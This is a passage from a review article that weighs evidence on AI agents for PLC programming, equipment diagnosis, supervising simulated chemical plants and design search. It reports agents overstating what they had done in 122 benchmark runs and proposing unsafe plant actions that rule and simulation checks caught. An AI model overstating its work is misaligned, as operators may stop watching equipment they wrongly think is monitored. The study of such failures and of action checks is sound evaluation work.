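| Siemens: work two to five times as fast, 50% greater efficiency, up to 80% higher quality | Pilots with more than 100 companies in 19 countries | No definition of efficiency or quality, and no method of measurement |
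| Tu and colleagues: 45% less PLC development time at KUKA | Average from reports on several internal projects | No number of projects, spread of results or comparison group |
| Koziolek and colleagues: 94–96% less labour at ABB | Calculation from estimated working times | No timing of engineers doing the work, and no time for reviewing the logic |

The ABB calculation is open enough to check. The researchers estimated how long an engineer would need to review a diagram, allowing for example one minute per connection, and got a median of 42.8 minutes. They assumed that drawing the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long, or 85.6 to 128.4 minutes. With Spec2Control, they allowed five minutes for correcting obvious errors. The saving is therefore

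1 − 5/85.6 = 94.2% to 1 − 5/128.4 = 96.1%

They left out the review because both methods need one. But an engineer who spends the same 42.8 minutes either way saves a smaller share of the whole job:

1 − (5 + 42.8)/(85.6 + 42.8) = 62.8% to 1 − (5 + 42.8)/(128.4 + 42.8) = 72.1%

That would still be a large saving, if the estimates are right. It would shrink if the generated diagrams contain logic errors that take more than five minutes to fix, or if people need more time to review a diagram they didn't draw.

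The Siemens figures are harder to interpret. Work that goes two to five times as fast takes 50% to 80% less time. A 50% gain in efficiency could mean the same work in half the hours, or 50% more work in the same hours, which would cut the time per project by only a third. Siemens claims the gains in efficiency and quality only for "assigned tasks", and speeding up one task shortens the whole project by less. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes three times as fast, the whole project takes about 27% less time.

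The number of pilots shows that many companies were willing to try the agent, and some customers gave specific accounts of using it. One builder of car production lines says that new engineers learned their way around a project in days instead of weeks because they could ask the agent which blocks control a particular station. This use carries less risk than writing code because a wrong answer doesn't change the program.

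Customers and reviewers are more cautious about the code itself. Ron Knight, head of engineering at the pilot customer Prism Systems, says in an account published by Siemens that developers are still essential for writing good prompts and for the overall design of the process. Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a review by a PLC trainer, reports Siemens's warning that it can't guarantee that generated PLC code is correct and that engineers must check it.

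KUKA's 45% figure is perhaps the most useful of the three because it covers whole programming jobs. Tu and colleagues say that programming and debugging a typical custom project takes about one person-month, so the saving would be roughly nine working days. But the figure comes from the organisation that built the tool, and teams may have tried the agent first on projects that suited it.

The same paper quotes an engineer whose customer asked for a complete set of PLC programs the day before a holiday. With the agent, the team finished the code in one day. Commissioning at the customer's site was planned for after the holiday, so the programs had not yet run the customer's machines when the engineer gave this account.

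## Can agents diagnose equipment and plan maintenance?

Agents can collect the evidence for a diagnosis and draft a work order, but they still make too many mistakes to do this unchecked. The best model of 2025 completed about 65% of the tasks in IBM's public test, and a 2026 model passed 81% of a different set. The researchers who run these tests don't yet have data linking the scores to fewer breakdowns or false alarms in a plant.

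### From an alarm to a work order

Industrial sites can produce hundreds of alarms an hour. For each one that matters, a technician looks up whether the machine has had the same problem before and what fixed it, finds the right procedure, checks that the signal is real and writes a recommendation, usually a work order. NVIDIA considers this routine consistent enough to automate and has published a design for an agent that does it.

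The evidence is spread over several systems. Sensor histories show what changed, work orders record earlier repairs, and manuals give the procedure. A failure-mode table lists the ways each component can fail, with causes such as wear or shock loading. The agent has to combine all of these before it can say anything useful about one machine.

Hitachi's new product for process plants pairs a conventional monitoring system with an AI agent, according to Mynavi News' *日立、設備故障の予兆検知と診断を連携するフィジカルAIソリューションを開発* (2026). The system monitors temperatures, pressures and flows for unusual behaviour. Its alert starts the agent, which combines the signal with piping diagrams and maintenance records and proposes causes and remedies. This division is sensible because a statistical program can monitor thousands of signals with far less computation than a language model. Hitachi expects fewer sudden stoppages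 but does not report how often the proposed cause is right.

### What AssetOpsBench tests

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's test of 141 tasks, which the researchers spent 18 months developing with reliability engineers. The tasks use data from two air handlers and four chillers, which supply cold water to a data centre. The data include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 entries from failure-mode tables and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. The agents work on stored data and can't affect the equipment.

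One of the four specialist agents fetches sensor readings, and another matches failure modes to the sensors that could reveal them. A third uses a model trained on time series to make forecasts and look for anomalies. The fourth analyses work orders by writing and running Python code. Of the tasks, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several.

A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grades each run on task completion, data retrieval and verification of the result. It receives the question, the record of the run and an expert's description of a correct response. The researchers average five gradings of each run.

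They also had four experts grade 40 tasks from the same information. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.79 for data retrieval, 0.71 for verification and lowest, at 0.62, for task completion, which is the headline score. GPT-4.1 did worse as a judge, with a kappa of 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own runs and could have been biased in their favour.

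### Scenario 507

In this task, the agent is asked to forecast how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. It has to work out that "energy consumption" means the sensor called power input, fetch the sensor's history and try to forecast from it. But every reading from 20 to 25 April is 0.0, because the chiller was off. The correct response is to report this and say that the data are insufficient for a forecast.

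When a chiller is off and its readings are all zeros, a forecasting program can still run on them and will probably predict more zeros. That prediction might be right if the chiller stays off, but the readings contain no information about when somebody will switch it on again. A manager who mistook the zeros for a real forecast could plan the week's energy use around them.

Zeros can also come from a dead sensor. The benchmark's data include signals such as the chiller's load and condenser water flow, which could help an agent distinguish a dead sensor from a chiller that is off. If the data show 60% load and zero power, the power meter has probably failed. The expected answer doesn't require this check, but a maintenance engineer would want it to know whether the meter needs replacing.

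### Fixing the plan first

Patel and colleagues ran the same specialists in a step-by-step design, with a supervisor calling them one at a time, and in a plan-first design, with a reviewer checking the plan before they began. GPT-4.1 did much worse with the plan:

| GPT-4.1 | Supervisor | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65% | 38% |
| Steps, tasks for one specialist | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Time, tasks for one specialist | 104 s | 93 s |
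| Steps, tasks for several specialists | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Time, tasks for several specialists | 218 s | 180 s |

Planning first more than halved the number of steps but saved only 11% to 17% of the time, too little to justify a completion rate 27 points lower. No model completed more than 46% of tasks with this design. In Scenario 507, a fixed plan would assume that there is something to forecast, which may explain the low completion rates. These results cover only 2025 models and one planner.

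Granite 3.3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, completed 15 of 20 sensor tasks and 19 of 23 forecasting and anomaly tasks, but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. A plant that wants to keep its data on site could run a small model for sensor, forecasting and anomaly tasks and use a larger one for work orders.

### How the runs failed

The researchers sorted 881 runs of the supervisor design by a published list of 14 failure types. Faults in the system's design were the most common. In about 10% of cases an agent should have asked for clarification and didn't, so the researchers let the specialists ask the supervisor questions. Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. That is a point above GPT-4.1's rate, which was measured in the harness without this feature.

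An automated review then looked for failures that the list didn't cover. It found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors, 122 in which the agent overstated what it had done, and 110 of ambiguous or superfluous output. Overstatement is probably the most dangerous of these in maintenance. A typical request in the benchmark is to set up an alert for excessive power use, and an operator who wrongly believes the alert exists may stop watching the machine. A completion check could look for the alert in the monitoring system.

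### Newer models and unfamiliar machines

*PHMForge* (2026) has 99 tasks on predicting failures, classifying faults and judging the health, safety and cost of equipment. In the coding harness Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 64.6%. The tasks differ from IBM's original set, so the rise from 65% on that set to 81% here does not measure progress. The paper cites about 85% as the usual requirement for unsupervised operation. With 99 tasks, a score near 81% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so Opus 4.6 may already meet that requirement on similar tasks. Whether 85% is good enough depends on the consequences of the remaining failures.

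The score also depends heavily on the question's wording and the machine it concerns. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) summarises follow-up tests in which the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the questions were vague, as an operator's often are. The pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. Without the specialised tools, completion dropped from 80.8% to 25%, a much larger effect than most harness changes have on software tasks.

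The original AssetOpsBench agents were just as uneven. A domain expert judged more than 90% of their answers correct on 42 tasks from a live production system, but the agents completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults in metro trains. The production result is encouraging, but those tasks are not public, and a plant with different equipment from IBM's should expect to test the agent again.

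The 2026 scores are lower on a related problem, diagnosing computer systems. On ITBench-AA, a test built with IBM and described by Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% at $5.38 a task. Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download, scored 37% at $0.14 a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per investigation, compared with Gemma's 58, but scored 30%.

### Leaving the counting to a database

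In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) argue that many of the failures in AssetOpsBench occur when a model working from stored documents does a task that a database does exactly. To count a chiller's events in 2019, for example, the model has to find every relevant record, check its date and keep a correct count. They argue that the model should instead write the query and leave counting and joining to the query engine.

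They put the benchmark's data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and their relations as links. A sensor node, for instance, has a "monitors" link to each failure mode it can detect. The graph has 12,647 nodes. The model sees a description of the graph, writes a query, gets one retry if the query fails, and turns the result into an answer. These are the scores on the 139 tasks in an early release of the benchmark, with the published GPT-4.1 score for comparison:

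| System | Passed by the benchmark's scoring program | Task completion graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with documents | – | 65% |
| GPT-4 writing graph queries | 82% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.1 writing graph queries | 83% | 70.8% |
| Hand-written routines, no language model | 99% | – |

The rise from 65% to 82–83% that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru emphasise compares figures from different columns. Under the same grading instructions, GPT-4.1 gained about 6 points, though that comparison still uses two different judges. The researchers also improved their prompt on the same tasks that they report. It went through three versions, and the first passed only 55% of tasks, partly because it gave the model the wrong names for the graph's properties. They used their own company's graph database and ran each test once.

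The data-retrieval score was 51% with the graph, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1 with documents. The researchers attribute the gap entirely to tasks that need a forecast, which no query can produce. That may not be the whole explanation, because even if all of the roughly 35 forecasting tasks scored zero, the others would average only 68%.

The 99% came from routines that engineers wrote for the benchmark's own families of tasks, knowing in advance what kinds of questions to expect. For 53 of the 139 answers, the routines used built-in knowledge and didn't query the graph at all. They took 63 milliseconds per question, while the models took 6 to 11 seconds. Routines like these are worth writing for questions that come up every day at a plant.

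The principle is sound, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The database may not need to be a graph, since an ordinary relational database also counts and joins exactly, and the researchers didn't test one. Graphs have a clearer advantage for questions that require following a chain of dependencies, such as which equipment would lose cooling if a chiller failed.

Ten types of machine were missing from the graph, so a model added their likely failure modes and sensors, each tagged as model-supplied. The resulting answers passed 72 of 88 tasks. Without the tags, someone querying the graph later could not tell the model's guesses from data in an engineer's table. Real records are messier than the benchmark's. The same chiller might appear as "CH06", "Chiller-6" and "Chiller #6", and a query for one name will miss the events stored under the others.

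### Generating more tasks

It took eighteen months to produce 141 questions about two kinds of machine. In *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to write the tasks, starting with power transformers. Their program builds a profile of the machine from papers, standards and the available sensors and tools, then decides how many tasks each specialist should get and generates them. Ordinary software rejects duplicates and tasks that refer to missing sensors or tools, and a model gets a limited number of attempts to repair the rejected tasks.

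The program can also write tasks that have no proper answer because the machine doesn't exist or the readings are missing. More tests like scenario 507 would be valuable, since agents seem prone to overstating their results.

Caching and parallel work made the program eight times as fast for 50 tasks, with a quality score of 74.2 compared with 73.8 for the slower version. This shows that the speedup didn't reduce quality, but not that the tasks are as good as those an engineer would write. In one published example, the agent must compare carbon monoxide with carbon dioxide in a transformer, and use oxygen if the carbon dioxide readings are missing. Engineers compare the two carbon gases for signs that the paper insulation is breaking down, and oxygen is a poor substitute. An engineer should read the tasks before anyone relies on the scores.

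### Whether a high rank carries over

IBM's 2025 competition gives some evidence on whether agents that lead a public ranking also do well on new problems. According to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, 149 teams registered and 11 earned a full ranking. All used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Each team could see its scores on 11 public tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about other types of equipment.

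Public and hidden ranks had a correlation of 0.69 for entries that changed the planning and −0.13 for those that changed how the agents carried out a plan. The public leader in execution fell from eight tasks solved to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

These results don't show that skill in execution fails to transfer. Only 13 entries were compared, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. An agent that solves 55% of such tasks in the long run will have a standard error of 15 percentage points on a set of 11, so a drop from eight tasks solved to five could easily be luck. The ranking was also too coarse to be of much use, and a different team won under 56% of the alternative weightings the organisers tried.

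The code of the best execution entries is more informative. These teams kept the usual designs and added safeguards, such as cleaning up outputs, choosing among responses, limiting the context and switching to another method after a failure.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well their position holds up on new tasks, other machines and reworded questions. They draw on 14 extensions of AssetOpsBench, mostly unpublished project reports, and have not yet tested the proposal. One extension shows how a single score can hide errors. It ran 3.5 times as fast by reusing stored answers to similar questions, but about a quarter of its decisions to reuse an answer were wrong, mainly because the similar requests concerned different machines. Even a benchmark that ranks agents consistently could be a poor guide to how they perform in a plant. To check this, researchers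 would need records of how often operators overrule the agent and how often its alarms are false.

### NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint

The design for investigating production problems that NVIDIA published in November 2026 has a manager agent and several specialists. In the example, they deal with a faulty circuit board:

1. An inspection camera on the assembly line flags the board.
2. A visual inspection agent examines it again.
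3. A fleet agent sends a robot to take it to the rework station.
4. A root-cause agent looks for anomalies in the line's time-series data.
5. The system produces a report with the evidence and a recommended correction.

The developers choose which decisions an operator must review, and separate software enforces the access rules. Everything can run on a computer inside the factory. NVIDIA demonstrated the fleet agent with a robot simulator. An ordinary workflow could handle most of the sequence, but not the search for the cause.

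There is little evidence of benefit so far. NVIDIA says that agents built with the blueprint can cut costs by up to 20% when they plan rush orders at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen. That claim is about production planning, not maintenance, and it gives only the maximum saving. When NVIDIA first announced the blueprint, in June 2026, Foxconn projected an 80% improvement in the time needed for root-cause analysis and a 10% decrease in machine failures. Advantech had already deployed a manager agent in its own factories, but the agent controlled energy use, and its 10% saving was also a projection.

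Foxconn could check its projection by recording the time from each alarm to a confirmed cause, with and without the agent. It would also need to record what technicians find when they open the machine, because a faster diagnosis doesn't help if it identifies the wrong part.

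## Can agents supervise a running plant?

Agents have kept simulated chemical plants running through faults that would otherwise have shut them down. They have done worse at holding a plant steady, which conventional controllers already do well. Language models could change setpoints on real equipment in only a few published trials.

### Why the model sits above the controllers

In these experiments, the model proposes a new setpoint or an equipment change, such as starting a spare pump, every few minutes or when an alarm sounds. It never moves a valve directly. The ordinary controllers still do the fast work, because a model is too slow for it.

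*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes this arrangement in the terms control engineers use for unreliable networks. A slow answer acts like a delayed signal, and a wrong answer acts like a disturbance. If a call to the model fails, the controllers keep the last setpoint. The plant should stay near its target if the controllers can withstand disturbances of a certain size and the model's errors stay below that size. The deviation from the target grows with the errors and with the time between calls. Du and Chan offer this as a design template, not a theorem. Someone still has to prove both conditions for each plant, and few such proofs exist.

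*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) advises against using an agent to handle faults when existing rules already cover the fault, when the plant must react within milliseconds, or when there are so few possible faults that engineers can program a response to each.

### Four ways to check an action

An action check decides whether a proposal may reach the controllers. The experiments use four kinds:

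- **Fixed rules.** Ordinary software tests the proposal against written conditions, for example that the pump exists, the setpoint is in range and the operating procedure allows the step.
- **Simulation.** A digital twin starts from the plant's current state, applies the proposal and runs ahead, often by 30 minutes. The harness rejects the proposal if the simulated plant crosses a limit.
- **Rules plus simulation.** The proposal has to pass both.
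- **A second model as judge.** Another model call reads the proposal and accepts or rejects it.

Rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they can't predict how the plant will respond. A reactor's temperature setpoint may be within the permitted range and still be unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A simulation can detect this if its model of the plant is good, but it takes longer, so the harness has time for fewer retries. A judge model needs neither rules nor a simulator, but it may share the first model's errors.

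Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, traces this kind of check to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and others developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a complex controller runs the equipment until it nears a state from which a simple, trusted controller could not recover it. The simple controller then takes over. Engineers therefore have to show that the simple controller and the switch are safe, but not that the complex controller is. Many agent harnesses can reject a proposal but have no trusted controller to choose a safe action instead, so the plant keeps its old setpoint.

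Engineers can derive some of the rules from a plant's existing documents. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) uses the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of how the vessels, pipes, valves and sensors connect. Software follows the connections to check that the named device exists, that a command can move it, and that the proposal is consistent with the position the device takes on failure. It also identifies what the change would affect downstream. In a test on 43 purpose-written proposals, the checks caught every bad proposal of the kinds they covered. In 50 runs with language models, the models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario, and the checks again caught all those of the covered kinds. These results suggest that the software works as intended, but a rule should catch the error it was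 written for, and commands that the rules allow but that have bad consequences are harder to catch.

A check cannot always turn a bad proposal into a good one. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested agents on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks. All 60 runs succeeded with GPT-4.1-mini, and 51 did with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve it needed, but it often also switched on the main pump when that pump was failing. Rejections and retries rescued only 44% of the runs that needed correction.

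### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares all four checks with one another and with having no check, on the same simulated plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column purifies the acetone. Eight controllers hold the temperatures, pressures and levels. Eleven interlocks, which the agent cannot override, take protective action when a measurement crosses a limit, and six of them stop the plant.

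The agent can propose up to three commands at a time. It can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, or request emergency cooling or the release of hydrogen. If a check rejects the proposal, the model can try up to three more times.

Ten of the 20 scenarios have one fault, and the rest combine two or three. Without an agent, 18 end in a plant stop. With agents, the numbers of stops were:

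| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules plus simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Same model as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |

For the three better models, the agent accounts for nearly all of the improvement. They had 5 to 8 stops with a check and 7 without one. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance.

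The number 7 probably recurs because almost every configuration failed the same seven scenarios. Four involve a loss of cooling in the column's condenser, and a separate search found no single permitted action that would have saved the plant. In the other three, liquid leaks from the reflux drum, which collects the condensed product. An agent can usually handle the remaining 11 scenarios that stop an unattended plant. Eight of those include a failed pump with a working standby beside it. The right response is to start the standby, which ordinary automation could do with one rule per pump.

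A check made a large difference only for Llama 3.2 3B. Fixed rules cut its stops from 13 to 7, though apparently not by blocking dangerous actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing when unchecked, but with the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The rules require the model to complete a record that names the hazard, the evidence and the relevant procedure, and each rejection includes suggested corrections. Completing this record may have steered the model toward a useful command, but the configurations also differed in how they planned, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

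The judge was a second call to the same small model, and with Llama the judge raised the number of stops to 15. A model that can't interpret a fault correctly is unlikely to identify a good response to it.

### How a legal command can stop the plant

Checks mattered more in an earlier version of the experiment, in which GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. There were 9 stops without a check, 5 with rules alone, 5 with simulation alone, 6 with both and 11 with a judge. Acting more often gives an agent more chances to do harm, which may explain the difference, but the method of diagnosis and the feedback also changed between the versions.

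In one of these runs, the unchecked agent made the kind of mistake that rules can miss. The reflux drum began to leak 10 minutes into the run, and the agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The command was valid and the setpoint was in range, but the level controller responded by drawing off more product, so the drum emptied faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

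With the simulation check, the harness instead reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running until the scheduled end of the leak.

Giving the model more information did not reliably prevent such errors. In some follow-up trials, Vyas and Mercangöz added an operating manual and descriptions of the plant's dynamics, and they tried the larger GPT-5 mini. In several trials, both models still proposed sending more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining.

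### Reaching a target and holding it

Rosenthal's study separates two jobs a supervisor might do. It uses a simulated distillation column that should deliver a product of 99% purity at the top and leave only 1% of that product in the liquid at the bottom. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash can change the two purity setpoints every five minutes.

The comparison is between model-predictive control (MPC) with fixed setpoints and MPC with an agent adjusting the setpoints. MPC is an established method in which a controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the effects of possible moves and choose the best ones.

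Rosenthal added up how far the product strayed from the specification over time. These are the 95th percentiles of that error, so they describe the bad runs more than the typical ones:

| Task | MPC with fixed setpoints | MPC with agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification under new feed conditions | 162.1 | 58.6 |
| Hold the specification after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The agent reduced the error by almost two thirds on the first task but increased it about tenfold on the second. MPC was at a disadvantage on the first task because it relied on a linear approximation of the column, which becomes less accurate far from normal operation. Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear version or one that changes its settings with the operating conditions, and either might have narrowed the gap. About 416 of the agent's 800 runs on this first task failed to finish, so the result may be skewed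 towards the runs that finished.

On the second task, a supervisor can add little. The specification hasn't changed, and the best decision is usually to leave the setpoints alone. But as the product drifted away from the specification, the agent sometimes moved the setpoint to follow it, treating the disturbed state as the new goal. With 20% more feed at one operating point, this happened in six of ten runs.

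The original prompt told the model to minimise the error without making clear that the error meant distance from the fixed specification. One additional instruction reduced drifting runs from six to zero and the median error from 6.40 to 0.126. The tenfold gap is therefore partly due to the prompt. Rosenthal tried the improved prompt at only three operating points and kept the original for the main results, as the study's plan required. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, was also worse than MPC at handling disturbances, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

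Rosenthal recommends leaving routine control to MPC and calling the agent when the plant needs a new plan. That combination is sensible but untested. Removing MPC looks like a bad idea, since an agent placed directly above simpler controllers did worse in every disturbance test than the same controllers running with fixed setpoints.

### What 590 interventions mean

Rosenthal also tested the agent with a check that simulates the column 30 minutes ahead and compares the result with nine limits. If the result breaks any limit, the harness restores the last setpoint that passed.

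This check limited the drift but did not correct it. The first small steps away from the specification were safe for the next 30 minutes, so the check allowed them. By the time it blocked a step, the last accepted setpoint was already wrong. At the operating point where six runs drifted, the 95th-percentile error fell from 11.46 to 0.77, but none of the runs examined returned to the specification within the hour. A Simplex design would have included a trusted controller to return the column to the specification.

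Over 200 runs, the check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. This total overstates how dangerous the agent was, because 534 of the blocks came from the way Rosenthal had set the limits. The top product's specified purity and its upper limit were both 0.99. After many disturbances, the MPC controller settled 0.000036 to 0.00063 above the specification. The simulation counted this as a violation, even when the agent had proposed exactly the specified purity.

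Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run because no earlier setpoint had passed | 51 |

The 534 blocks caused by the badly placed purity limit overlap with the 318 blocks that stopped harmful proposals. Only 56 blocks had a different cause, so the limit stopped at least 318 − 56 = 262 of the harmful proposals. The check was right in these cases largely by accident, because it would probably have blocked the specification too, and the benefit came from the setpoint it fell back on.

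When the feed fell by 20% in normal operation, the check reduced the median error from 0.198 to 0.061. It blocked 11 of the model's 12 proposals in each of these runs, so the model had almost no influence on the column.

At another operating point, where the unchecked agent had behaved well, the same limit ended all 50 runs at the first proposal, which was simply the specification. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit. A target of 0.989, for example, would leave more room than the largest overshoot the study measured. Rosenthal has not yet rerun the tests with such a margin.

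### Stronger models and a simple rule table

The models in *OperAItor* are small, and better ones can do more. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a benchmark for decades. There were 39 runs, covering 13 scenarios with three patterns of sensor noise each. Basic control kept the plant within its hard limits in 24 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort did so in all 39, at $2.32 a run, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the same at $0.07 a run.

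The agent could change setpoints or switch on protective functions that engineers had designed in advance. Rules and a simulation checked its proposals. In the hardest scenario, Sonnet 5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve, chose the wrong protective function and let the plant trip. At high effort, it correctly identified an imbalance in the reactants and cut production in stages while the right function took effect. These are only two runs, but they show how a wrong diagnosis can lead to a series of permitted but useless actions.

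However, a fixed table of alarm responses and a controller built by experts also kept the plant within its limits in every scenario where basic control had failed to. The agent was better than the table at diagnosis, naming the true cause in all 15 runs where the plant would otherwise have tripped, while the table did so in 2. (Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run.) A correct diagnosis could save an operator hours of searching, but it did not make this plant any safer during the test. The agent was also cautious, running one reactant feed about 19% below the expert controller's level.

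### What the simulations leave out

In both *OperAItor* and Rosenthal's study, the simulation that checks an action is an exact copy of the simulated plant. No real digital twin is that accurate. Suppose a twin predicts that a change will raise a column's pressure from 1.00 to 1.28 bar, below the trip point of 1.35 bar. If the real column responds 30% more strongly, the pressure will reach 1.364 bar and the plant will stop. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* lists dependence on precise digital models as a limitation of its prototypes.

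Faulty sensors cause a related problem. In one *OperAItor* fault, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. To bring the reading back to 3.0 bar, the controller pushes the true pressure toward 4.2 bar, past the first interlock at 4.0 bar. The simulation check uses the true pressure because it copies the simulated plant's internal state. A twin in a factory would have to estimate the pressure from the factory's sensors, possibly including the faulty one, and could approve an action that makes matters worse.

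*OperAItor* also pauses the plant while the agent decides. With Mistral 7B and the simulation check, a decision took 405 seconds on average. A failed reflux pump stops the plant after about 6.9 minutes (414 seconds). If the plant had kept running, even an agent that began work at the moment of failure would have had about nine seconds left to start the standby pump and restore the flow. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules needed 28 seconds, so for this fault a fast, simple check may be more useful than a thorough one.

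Alhazmi's test is more realistic on two of these points. Accepted actions took effect after a simulated delay, about three minutes in the published example, and the forecast did not include the disturbance upsetting the plant. Its success suggests that agents can tolerate some delay and some error in the twin. But the forecast came from the benchmark's own model in normal condition, which probably matches the simulated plant much more closely than a refinery's twin could match the real one.

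### Trials on real equipment

Many reports of AI controlling a building or a plant concern reinforcement learning rather than language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning controller is a numerical program that learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn the highest reward. It can fill the same role as an agent. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes controllers that choose the temperature the fast loop should hold and leave the loop itself unchanged. But they need a carefully designed reward and training for a particular task, whereas the language models in the plant experiments above worked from written descriptions without such training. A successful trial of one technology is therefore weak evidence that the other would work.

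The longest trial of a language model described in recent reviews took place in an office and ran for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) classifies 15 papers on the control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and the only two based on a real deployment with occupants both come from this trial. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), the model cut energy use by 47.9% and discomfort by 26.3% compared with the baseline.

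These gains are large, but they come from one office over less than two months, and they depend on how well the building was run before. In a study of a hospital's chillers, a method based on a language model saved only 1.9% more energy than an expert's policy. Mistakes are also less serious in an office than in a chemical plant, because people can complain about the cold long before anything breaks.

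*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports the test closest to industrial conditions. Agents changed setpoints on an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, of the kind that supplies very dry air to industrial rooms. It is a test plant, but it has commercial equipment controlled by a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. With so few runs, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%.

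The researchers checked each action with fixed rules rather than a digital twin. The rules tested whether the agent was allowed to change the setpoint, whether the new value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed something on the plant. They also limited the size of each step and the total change per hour, and required a wait between changes. The software read each new value back from the equipment and recorded every command, accepted or refused. Because every command had to pass these rules, the 12 successes are results of the agents and the rules combined.

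Joo and Kim also tested what information helped the agents. They replayed nine tasks from the plant's records, some based on real incidents, using four models with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters. Giving the models a description of the plant's sensors, connections and past problems made them about 20 percentage points more likely to avoid the most tempting mistake in each task. The smallest model's overall score improved as much as the largest one's, which is encouraging for plants that want to run a small model on site to keep their data there. The models used lessons from past incidents when these were in the prompt but seldom looked them up in the operating journal.

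## Can agents design chips, products and materials by testing their own proposals?

Agents can improve a design when a program or laboratory can score each proposal and the score measures what engineers want. One formula found this way recovers about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Agents do much worse when they have to operate professional engineering software. A search can also produce designs that score well because of flaws in the scoring, not because they are better.

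### Propose, score and revise

The method is a loop:

```
database = the starting design and its score
until the budget runs out:
    parents   = a few earlier designs, mostly good ones
    candidate = model(task, parents, their scores)
    if candidate breaks a fixed rule: discard it and start the next pass
    score     = evaluate(candidate)
    add candidate and score to database
test the best few designs outside the loop
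```

The evaluator can be a compiler, a physics simulation, an optimisation solver or a laboratory robot. Engineers used such loops long before language models, but they had to hand-write the rules for altering a design, such as changing one number at random. A language model can read the design and its scores and suggest a change that makes engineering sense. The database also keeps some weaker but unusual designs, because small changes to the current best one may not produce a better one.

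The cost and duration of each test affect how many designs an agent can try and how often it can learn from the results. If a simulation takes ten seconds, one computer can test 8,640 designs a day, and the model can use each result in its next proposal. A reaction that takes 20 hours allows about one test a day, so a laboratory has to run thousands side by side, and the model can revise its proposals only a few times.

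A quick preliminary test can save a lot of computing time. Suppose a full simulation takes an hour and a one-minute check can rule out 90% of candidates. Checking 1,000 candidates and simulating the remaining 100 takes about 117 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to simulate them all. However, the check might discard the design that would have performed best in the full simulation.

Slow tests also make a stronger model worth its price, because it needs fewer proposals. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) compares Google DeepMind's system of that name with its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch used millions of proposals from small models, and each test could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals from stronger models, so each test can use around 100 hours of computing.

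### A scheduling formula for Google's data centres

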